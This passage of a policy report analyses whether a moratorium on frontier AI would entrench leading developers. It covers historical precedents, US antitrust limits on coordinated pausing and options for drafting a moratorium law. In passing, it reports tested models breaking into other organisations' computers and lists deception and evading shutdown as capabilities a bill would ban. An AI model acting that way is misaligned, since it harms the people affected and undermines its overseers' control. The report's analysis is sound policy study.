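Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how websites reacted. Most sites use outside vendors for services such as advertising, video and visitor statistics, and a visitor's browser contacts those vendors when it opens the page. The researchers, connecting as if from France, recorded these contacts on more than 27,000 popular sites just before enforcement began and 13 more times by early December.

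They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with ten equal companies scores 1,000. The index rises when websites mostly drop smaller vendors, but doesn't change if every vendor loses the same proportion of its websites.

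| Measure | Before enforcement | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Vendors per site, advertising | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in May 2018, websites used about 15% fewer technology vendors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. Concentration among advertising vendors was 25% higher. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one of them, 98.9% kept Google's. By December the overall effect had disappeared, but advertising was still about 6% more concentrated than before the GDPR.

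The first-week figures are the most convincing, because about three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline. The researchers had no proper control group, since the law also affected many websites outside the EU, and they had only one scan from before enforcement. Vendor use had been growing for years, which makes the later figures harder to interpret. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped fearing punishment and gone back to smaller vendors. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last.

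The overall index peaked far below the 2,500 points at which American regulators then called a market highly concentrated. It counted websites rather than revenue and did not measure prices. Still, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it.

The effect on mobile apps seems to have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store to estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. But the law doesn't necessarily favour incumbents in every market. *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition* points out that privacy rules can also weaken the advantage a large company gets from the data it has collected.

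Customers' response to the GDPR is worrying for AI. Businesses unsure which models they could lawfully use during a moratorium might also choose the best-known supplier, even if the rule treated every developer alike. But the GDPR added costs and legal risks while competition continued. It didn't stop anyone from developing a better product, so it is better evidence about the approval rules after a pause than about the pause itself.

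### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. One kind gave bacteria resistance genes they didn't already have, and the other joined animal-virus genes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, 2025). The moratorium was voluntary, but everyone followed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

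The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. *Trust in Science* describes how some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and refined and partly lifted the restrictions. Federal research guidelines followed in 1976. No laboratory was exempt from the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two pioneers of gene cloning, signed Paul Berg's letter calling for it. Leaders in the field had therefore agreed to stop their own work, but only on the two kinds of experiment that seemed most dangerous.

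The industry came later. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and the company sold shares to the public in October 1980. *The Beginnings* calls the offering one of the most successful in history. The blogger Klee argues that the prospect of regulation scared much larger companies away from the field and gave the start-up room to grow, but this is one writer's interpretation.

The moratorium shows that leading researchers can stop briefly and agree on how to restart. It offers little evidence about market shares, because there was no market yet. Boyer was a leader before the halt and remained one afterwards, so his case doesn't show that a short pause gives followers a chance to overtake. Unlike frontier AI developers, the scientists belonged to a fairly small academic community and had no customers or multibillion-dollar contracts for computing power.

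### Which features go with entrenchment?

| Case | Length | Who could carry on | Entry | Position of the leaders | Evidence that the rule was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television licences | 3.5 years | Stations on air or with permits | No new licences | NBC and CBS dominated; DuMont closed in 1955 | Strong for entry, mixed for the networks |
| Doctor-owned hospitals | 16 years so far | General hospitals; existing doctor-owned ones at their current size | Almost none | Protected from one kind of competitor | Strong for entry, weak for concentration |
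| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Five nuclear-weapon states | Four more states, outside the treaty | All five still armed | Plausible, but other causes mattered |
| GDPR | Since 2018 | Nobody exempt | New apps fell by half | Google gained; most of the rise in concentration faded by December 2018 | Good for the first week, weaker later |
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months | Nobody exempt, but only two kinds of experiment stopped | Genentech founded the following year | No commercial leaders yet | Too little to measure |

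Grandfathering is most clearly linked to lasting advantages. It let existing television stations, hospitals and nuclear powers keep what they had while the rules held newcomers back. The GDPR also favoured leading firms, even though it did not exempt existing ones, but most of that effect was brief.

Scarce licences worsened the television freeze's effect on competition. When the freeze ended, there still weren't enough good channels for a fourth network, and only 14 stations without earlier permission got on the air in 1952. An AI pause could have a similar effect if a regulator approved only a few developers at a time. The effect would be smaller if any developer that met the safety standard could resume.

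Length also seems to matter, though these cases can't show how much. The recombinant DNA moratorium was the shortest and the only one in a field without established companies, so either could explain why it entrenched nobody. The television freeze was planned to last nine months but lasted three and a half years, which might have been too long for some companies that could have survived the planned freeze.

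Whether the rule binds the leaders may matter most, but none of these cases is a good test of that. NBC and CBS could sign up more stations and improve their programmes throughout the television freeze, and the nuclear powers kept designing better weapons. A moratorium that stopped the leading AI companies from improving their models would restrict them more, so it would probably entrench them less than the freeze entrenched NBC and CBS, unless the companies could keep using stronger models in-house.

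AI also changes much faster than television did. A VHF station from 1948 was still valuable in 1952, whereas an AI model could lose its lead within a three-year pause if trailing developers can keep training. But AI companies gain customers faster too. The number of television sets rose about twelvefold during the whole freeze, while Anthropic's revenue grew by slightly more than that in a single year. A much shorter pause could therefore harm newcomers as much as the television freeze did.

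DuMont needed a station in every city, but an AI company can serve customers almost anywhere from a few data centres, and open-weight models spread without anyone's approval. This makes it harder to shut followers out, but it also lets a leader with enough chips reach new customers without waiting for permission in each city. Computing capacity is the nearest equivalent to the scarce VHF channels, so a moratorium that also froze data-centre construction would be much more like the television freeze.

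## Can rival companies lawfully agree to pause?

In 1974, Paul Berg and his colleagues could halt their riskiest experiments with a letter because there was no market for gene cloning yet. If AI companies made each other the same promise, they would be competitors agreeing not to release new products. That could be illegal in the United States, even if they sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private pause, but it also protects trailing companies and customers from a pause that mainly benefits the leaders.

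### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves competitors made such an agreement, the court doesn't consider their reasons.

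Price-fixing is the best-known example. An agreement to limit output belongs in the same category because it has much the same effect. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread rises even if they never discuss prices. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause has the same form, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

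The Court's approach in that case was less strict than the quotation suggests. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI companies would struggle to claim the same exception, since each can build a model without the others' help. They could argue instead that a training pause isn't an ordinary output restriction because existing models stay on sale. But a pause would still restrict innovation, and the money the leaders saved by not racing would hurt their case.

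Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't argue in its defence that competition is too dangerous.

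Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. A court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. But the engineers could also have pointed to strangers who would die if a bridge collapsed. A joint safety standard is easier to defend than a halt because it can help competition by making customers more willing to buy. A moratorium of several years would probably be hardest to defend, since a court could ask why a shorter or narrower restriction wouldn't be enough.

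### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The most developed plan for a pause run by the companies comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to create biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training, fine-tuning and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use and stops publishing related research.
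3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model secures it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett don't define what counts as failing or which models are "similar", and a lot of money could depend on both definitions. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that is easier to agree with than any particular threshold.

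The scheme would probably entrench the leaders less than a moratorium that spares existing models. A pause could reduce the leaders' revenue immediately, because developers would also have to restrict access to similar models already in use. But the scheme would be hard on open-weight developers, because participants would have to promise not to release frontier models in a form they couldn't recall.

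Companies could also abuse the trigger. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly start a pause to delay its competitors, and that a trailing one might want a pause to catch up. They recommend transparent evaluations and whistleblower protection, since faking a dangerous result would probably require several teams to cooperate.

They describe four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk.

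| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that all the developers hire | The auditor | Lower than for a pausing agreement, but still real |
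| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Largely gone |

### Why an effective pause is legally riskier

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that stops on its own doesn't violate it, even if it hopes that others will follow. But it can't count on them to do so. As in the stag hunt, each developer would rather stop if it could trust the rest to stop too. To create that trust, the companies would want firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

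Felstead disagrees with Alaga and Schuett over whether a shared auditor would solve the problem. Each company would sign its own contract with the auditor and promise nothing directly to its competitors. Alaga and Schuett imagine that these separate agreements would avoid trouble, though they stress that they aren't antitrust experts. Felstead thinks the arrangement is more defensible than a direct agreement, but says it still works like a coordinated restraint, because one company's failed test stops another company's product. American courts have sometimes found a conspiracy in such a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, where competitors sign separate contracts with the same middleman knowing that the others will sign too. The auditor's independence might help show that safety was the real purpose, but it wouldn't necessarily change how a court classified the agreement.

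Some of the five steps are much safer than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety work with the sharing of cybersecurity information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat data were unlikely to raise concerns. By that reasoning, companies could probably warn each other about a vulnerability or a dangerous test result. Discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development is riskier, because it involves what each company will sell and when. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

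The companies could therefore carry out the first two steps, publish the results, and leave each competitor to decide for itself whether to pause. This would keep the legal risk fairly low, but a company that chose not to pause would break no promise.

Losing an antitrust case is expensive, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If ten million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court found that a year's slowdown had made their subscriptions worth 10% less, they would have lost $240 million and the companies would owe them $720 million. Business customers could claim far more. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, a 10% loss would come to about $6.7 billion a year, or $20 billion after tripling. Customers might find it hard to prove such losses, but Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court would deter a company's lawyers even if the company had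 a good chance of winning.

An agreement to pause that the United States permits could still be unlawful in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Alaga and Schuett think even conversations about pausing could violate it.

### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

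Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on the responses to Amodei's essay on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement. The article reports that the complaint also traces the coordination back to the statement that laboratory employees signed in July. That statement asked the government to support an international effort, so it is rather weak evidence of a private deal.

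The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would probably fail, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would hurt competitors.

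Their main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Executives who publicly praise a proposal haven't necessarily promised to do anything, and Anthropic released a new model less than two weeks later. But Amodei saw a legal risk. He wrote in his essay that the government should mediate talks between the labs or at least allow them, by granting a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

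Altman was less cautious. He welcomed a federal framework for safety but said that OpenAI could start building confidence in frontier AI without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He was probably right if he meant that each company could let outsiders check its safety work, but he was taking a considerable risk if he meant that rivals could already agree to slow down.

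The case had not progressed far by December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest reported ruling, in mid-November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything illegal.

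### Guidance from the agencies

The companies' lawyers have had little official guidance. In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The Justice Department invited comments until 24 April on which topics and technologies needed guidance. Felstead says several submissions asked for protection for AI laboratories that work together on safety.

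Restoring the old guidelines wouldn't protect a pause. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the DOJ and FTC had promised not to challenge collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. A pause works only if nearly all the leading developers join, and their combined share would be far above that limit. The promise also excluded agreements that are illegal per se.

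In March the FTC and the Justice Department had not said whether or when they would issue new guidance, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. This would suit a shared auditor, since the companies could submit the contracts before signing them. Felstead would like new guidelines to describe when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason, which would help. But neither guidelines nor a letter would stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing, and judges may find the agencies'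 views persuasive but don't have to follow them.

### A narrow exemption

An exemption passed by Congress could also block private lawsuits. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would cover much more than the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei described in his essay.

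Current and former officials have reacted coolly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. This is true of sharing threat data, but it doesn't help developers who think that they can be safe only if they all stop.

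Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another fears that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and cites the engineers' case to argue that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the agencies, but it also suggests that guidance alone can't make a multi-year pause lawful.

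Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants any mechanism for coordination to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for collusion. A narrow exemption could, for example, cover only pauses that follow a failed test, require a government observer at meetings, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year or two. Congress made a smaller concession in 1984 for joint research ventures. Companies that notify the agencies of such a venture are guaranteed the rule of reason and face only single rather than triple damages. An agreement not to do research would need a new law because the 1984 one doesn't cover it.

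An exemption would give the participants considerable power over everyone else. The leaders would know each other's plans and could write the test that starts a pause, while a smaller company outside the talks might learn what they had agreed only when customers asked whether it would comply. An exemption from Congress would also weaken that company's best legal means of challenging the agreement.

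### A law that orders the pause

If Congress ordered developers to stop, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a binding law isn't a conspiracy. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would work this way. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though he thought in June that it was the least likely in the near term. Section 1 would still apply to private agreements that went beyond the law, such as three developers agreeing to wait another six months after the regulator let them resume.

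A court could also order a halt. In November four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They rely on the state's unfair competition law, which also covers many unlawful business practices unrelated to competitors. An order against these five companies would leave every other developer free to continue. That would help followers catch up, and the order would do less for safety as those followers got closer to the frontier.

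A statute would normally bind every company above its threshold, including trailing companies that would never have signed a private agreement. This makes a statute better for safety, but it could also entrench the leaders more. A company like Cohere could refuse to join a private pause and keep training, but a statute would require it to stop, and it couldn't use antitrust law to challenge the rule.

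Antitrust law mostly governs what companies do, and doesn't prevent Congress from passing a law that favours some of them. The television freeze was a government order, so existing stations could profit from it without conspiring with anyone. Similarly, a law that spared existing AI models and barred new ones would give the leaders much of what they could gain from a private agreement, without the risk of triple damages. They could also lawfully lobby for it together. Followers would have to get their protection written into the statute.

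## Which rules would keep a pause from favouring the leaders?

A moratorium law would favour the leaders less if it bound them as tightly as everyone else and let followers legally reach the level where the leaders stopped. But many of the rules that would help followers would also make the pause less safe, and some would take useful products away from customers. No country has tried such a law for AI, so predictions about particular rules rest mainly on reasoning, though the television freeze and the law on doctor-owned hospitals offer some evidence about exempting existing businesses.

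Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, aren't sure that slowing AI down is worth the downsides. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues suggest two standards for any law that would do so. It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious developers, and it should not create a regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A badly drafted moratorium could do both.

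### What has to stop

If a law stops only the training of new models, the leaders can still fine-tune their existing ones, which means training them a little further for particular tasks. The leaders' products would keep improving, and followers would have weaker models to start from. Banning fine-tuning as well would narrow this advantage and make the pause safer, because fine-tuning can give a model dangerous skills.

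But developers also use fine-tuning for repairs. If someone finds a way to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer may have to retrain the model to prevent this. A law could allow such repairs if an outside tester runs the same capability tests before and after and finds no improvement. Leaders could still pass off some upgrades as repairs, since no set of tests covers everything customers value.

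Barring staff from using their company's strongest unreleased models for AI research is one of the few rules that would serve both safety and competition. It would slow recursive self-improvement and remove the leader's private advantage. Compliance would be hard to check, because an inspector can see that a data centre is busy but would need detailed records to know which model was running and what it was being used for. Safety staff would also need an exception to test the models.

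Stopping sales would hurt the leaders most. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $5.6 billion for every month its models were off the market. Fewer people could misuse the models, but customers would lose tools they rely on. Rules that allow sales can still limit how much the leaders lock in their customers.

### Which models to spare

How much grandfathering protects the leaders depends on which models count as existing. If the law spares only models already on sale, it can penalise careful developers. Suppose two companies finish equally good models in the same month. One releases its model after two weeks of testing, while the other plans to test for four months. If the law takes effect between the two release dates, only the first company can sell its model during the pause.

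Developers would also have warning of the law, because bills usually spend months in Congress, long enough to finish a training run or rush out a release. Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive to rush by exempting only models that were on sale when the bill was introduced, though that would worsen the problem for cautious developers.

A fairer rule would make every model pass the same safety tests, whether or not it was on sale before the pause. Existing models might get six months to pass, so that customers wouldn't lose them suddenly. Testing existing models would make the pause safer, because they can be as dangerous as new ones. But the rule would also let leaders release some of the stronger models they had been holding back, which would increase their lead over companies with nothing comparable. To prevent this, the law could allow new releases only if they were no more capable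 than the best model already on sale.

### Where the limit lies

Safety and competition conflict most over the compute threshold. A low threshold that falls as fast as methods improve is safer, but followers never catch up. A threshold that starts at the leaders' level and falls at the same rate lets followers catch up, but leaves more companies with frontier models.

Which of these is better depends on what the pause is for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. If that is the aim, another company reaching today's frontier does less harm than any company going beyond it. If the aim is to stop criminals from using today's models for cyberattacks, each additional supplier matters much more.

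The regulator must also be able to change the limit quickly. Congress would have to approve any change to the limit in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. If methods improve sixfold a year and Congress takes a year to vote, runs at the old limit will by then achieve six times as much. An official acting alone can change the limit faster, but companies will lobby that official every time.

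Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count towards the limit. When a larger model writes training examples for a smaller one, counting the larger model's compute would stop leaders from using their best models to improve smaller ones, but it would also stop followers from training on the leaders' outputs. The law could count that compute only when one company owns both models. Two leaders might then swap outputs to get around the rule, so it would also have to cover deals between them.

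### Chips and data centres

A ban on new data centres would stop the leaders from stockpiling chips for the restart, but it would preserve everyone's present share. If a leader has 500,000 chips and a follower has 50,000, the leader would still have ten times as many when the moratorium ended. If the law instead capped every company at 500,000 chips, the follower could buy more, but the total stock of chips would grow, and so would the possible jump in capability when development resumed.

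Sanders's bill from last March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop upgrades to large AI data centres as well as new construction, according to Congress.wiki's summary. Leaders presumably couldn't replace old chips with faster ones, so there would be a smaller jump when the moratorium ended. But followers would find it just as hard to expand.

Limiting the size of the first training runs after the pause might work better than limiting purchases. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a run of the maximum size would take about two months on the follower's 50,000 chips and about six days on the leader's 500,000. The leader could still do more experiments and serve more customers, but it couldn't use its stockpile to train a much larger model. This argument rests only on arithmetic, and it assumes that the regulator would keep the limit when companies with idle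 chips pressed for a higher one.

### Takeovers and exclusive contracts

American merger law sometimes allows a company to buy a failing competitor that can't find a buyer less harmful to competition. A long pause could put many followers in that position at once. A moratorium law could bar leaders from buying other developers until a year after training resumes. The ban would also have to cover acquihires, which achieve much the same result without a formal takeover.

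A ban on takeovers by the leaders could cause some of the failures it is meant to prevent, because investors may put less money into a follower if they can't sell it to the likeliest buyers. A failing company also has little money to guard a powerful model, which might be safer with a leader. A compromise would be to let other buyers bid first and have the regulator take charge of the model if nobody bids.

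Contracts may matter as much as takeovers. If the leaders sign their customers to exclusive five-year deals during a three-year pause, a follower that has caught up will find few customers free to switch. The law could let customers leave without penalty once new models go on sale. It could also forbid cloud companies from promising all their spare capacity to a single developer. Neither rule seems to make the pause less safe, but they could discourage cloud companies from building data centres, which they do partly because long contracts guarantee the income.

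### Who gets access to existing models?

Access to the leaders' models would help rivals catch up, but the kind of access matters greatly for safety. Leading companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing product, and a moratorium law could cancel that restriction. The work on distillation suggests that followers would then close the gap faster, but a model trained on a leader's answers can pick up the original's skills without its refusals of dangerous requests. If the follower then published its model's parameters, nobody could take them back.

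A safer rule would let rivals train on a leader's outputs only if they kept the resulting model on their own servers and ran the same safety tests. This would exclude open-weight developers, who are some of the leaders' most effective competitors. Drafters can't avoid this conflict between competition and safety, because the free copying that makes open-weight models good for competition also makes them hard to control.

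Independent researchers and public bodies need deeper access than competitors do. To find out why a model misbehaves, they may have to examine its parameters or retrain it. They can do this inside the leader's data centre, which carries much less risk of theft than taking a copy away. Their work would help followers only if they could publish it. Some findings about how to make a model safer would also help make one more capable.

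The law should at least stop leading developers from cutting off start-ups that already pay for their models. Requiring them to serve all lawful customers on similar terms would create little new danger, because the start-ups already use the models. The rule would need an exception for customers who misuse the models.

### Exemptions

Safety research will need some training runs. For example, researchers may want to build a model with a known fault to see whether their tests can find it. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety result that also improves the product. If a moratorium exempts safety research without conditions, leaders with large safety teams will gain most. The law could require researchers to publish their results and keep the trained models off the market. Some results would be too dangerous to publish, so a regulator would have to review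 them privately and decide what trailing developers may see.

An exemption for small developers would help new companies enter, but a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can do the same damage whether its owner has 50 employees or 50,000, and the smaller company's model is probably easier to steal. A leader could also use the exemption to evade the moratorium by funding a small company, letting it train the forbidden model and buying exclusive rights to the result.

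Lawmakers could close that route by counting a developer as large if a large company owns part of it, supplies most of its chips or has exclusive rights to its models. Many genuine followers would then lose the exemption, because they depend on money and computing power from big technology companies. A looser rule would keep them exempt, but it would also exempt some companies that are independent only on paper.

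It seems better to hold small developers to the same limits and pay their compliance costs. If audits and security cost $20 million a year per company, supporting 20 of them would cost $400 million a year, about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A fee on the leaders could cover that. The support wouldn't let anyone train a more dangerous model, and the regulator might get better audits from companies that could otherwise barely afford them.

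### Who restarts first?

The first company to get approval could have the only new frontier model on sale for months. If the regulator reviews applications in the order they arrive, the leaders will probably be first, since they have more lawyers and more practice with evaluators. The regulator could instead set a common deadline, review all the applications together and announce the results on the same day. Any company that met the standard could then resume, which would avoid the shortage of licences that followed the television freeze.

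The law could go further and let followers train up to the old frontier before anyone may exceed it. This would be safer than letting everyone start with their largest possible run, because regulators would begin with a level of capability they already knew. It would also give followers something to sell. But the leaders would have to wait even after proving that their next step was safe, and a foreign rival outside the agreement could use the time to overtake them. Fixing the wait at perhaps six months would limit that risk and stop a slow follower from holding up everyone else.

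| Drafting choice | Effect on safety | Effect on the leaders' advantage | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban fine-tuning as well as training | Better, if developers can still make repairs | Smaller | Reasoning |
| Ban unreleased models from in-house AI research | Better, but hard to check | Smaller | Reasoning, with weak support from METR's estimate |
| Stop sales of existing models | Better | Much smaller, at a high cost to customers | Published revenue |
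| Exempt models already on sale | Worse, if nobody tests them | Larger | Television freeze and hospital law |
| Low threshold that falls as fast as methods improve | Best | Lasts as long as the pause | Formula with disputed inputs |
| Threshold that starts at the old frontier and falls | Worse, because more companies hold such models | Smaller | Formula with disputed inputs |
| Freeze data-centre building | Better, with a smaller jump at the end | Larger | Reasoning, by analogy with television channels |
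| Bar leaders from buying followers | Mixed | Probably smaller | Reasoning |
| Let rivals train on leaders' outputs | Worse | Smaller | Experience with distillation |
| Exempt small developers from the limits | Worse, with a route for evasion | Smaller, unless leaders use it themselves | Reasoning |
| Pay small developers' compliance costs | Neutral or slightly better | Smaller | Reasoning |
| Restart together, up to the old frontier first | Better at home, riskier if foreign rivals carry on | Smaller | Reasoning, with some support from television |

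### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 5493, in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and would have the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that hadn't been released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules.

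Developers could probably keep selling models they have already released. The bar on deployment applies to unreleased systems, and that limit would make little sense if the pause also took released ones off the market. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also says that the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". The leaders could therefore keep their existing products on the market, though they couldn't improve them.

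The permanent ban makes this less certain. It covers superintelligence and any system with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, and reports that nobody could own or fund such a system either.

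Some existing models might already meet that description. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes several incidents this year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests. A court that read the list literally could force leading products off the market, which would end much of the leaders' advantage and disrupt many businesses.

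The sponsors seem to expect at least some repairs to models. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a one-page document from Sanders's office, says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But removing a capability usually means modifying the model, which the pause forbids, and the agency would have no staff to supervise the work until it opens. The bill needs a clear exception for repairs during the pause.

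The definition of superintelligence is now less likely to cover existing models. The summary covered AI that could match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, which arguably describes today's best models. The later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

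The ban on unreleased systems would put cautious developers at the kind of disadvantage that Fist and Khan want to avoid. If "deploy" in the bill covers only release to customers, the leaders' staff could keep using their strongest models throughout the pause, but if it includes internal use, the bill would remove one of the leaders' main advantages.

### How long would a follower need?

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. A follower held to 10²⁵ operations would have a fiftieth of that. The catch-up formula then gives

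t = ln(50) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly gain from better methods. The follower needs about 3.6 years if g is three, which is close to the rate Carlsmith uses, and about 2.2 years if g is six, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

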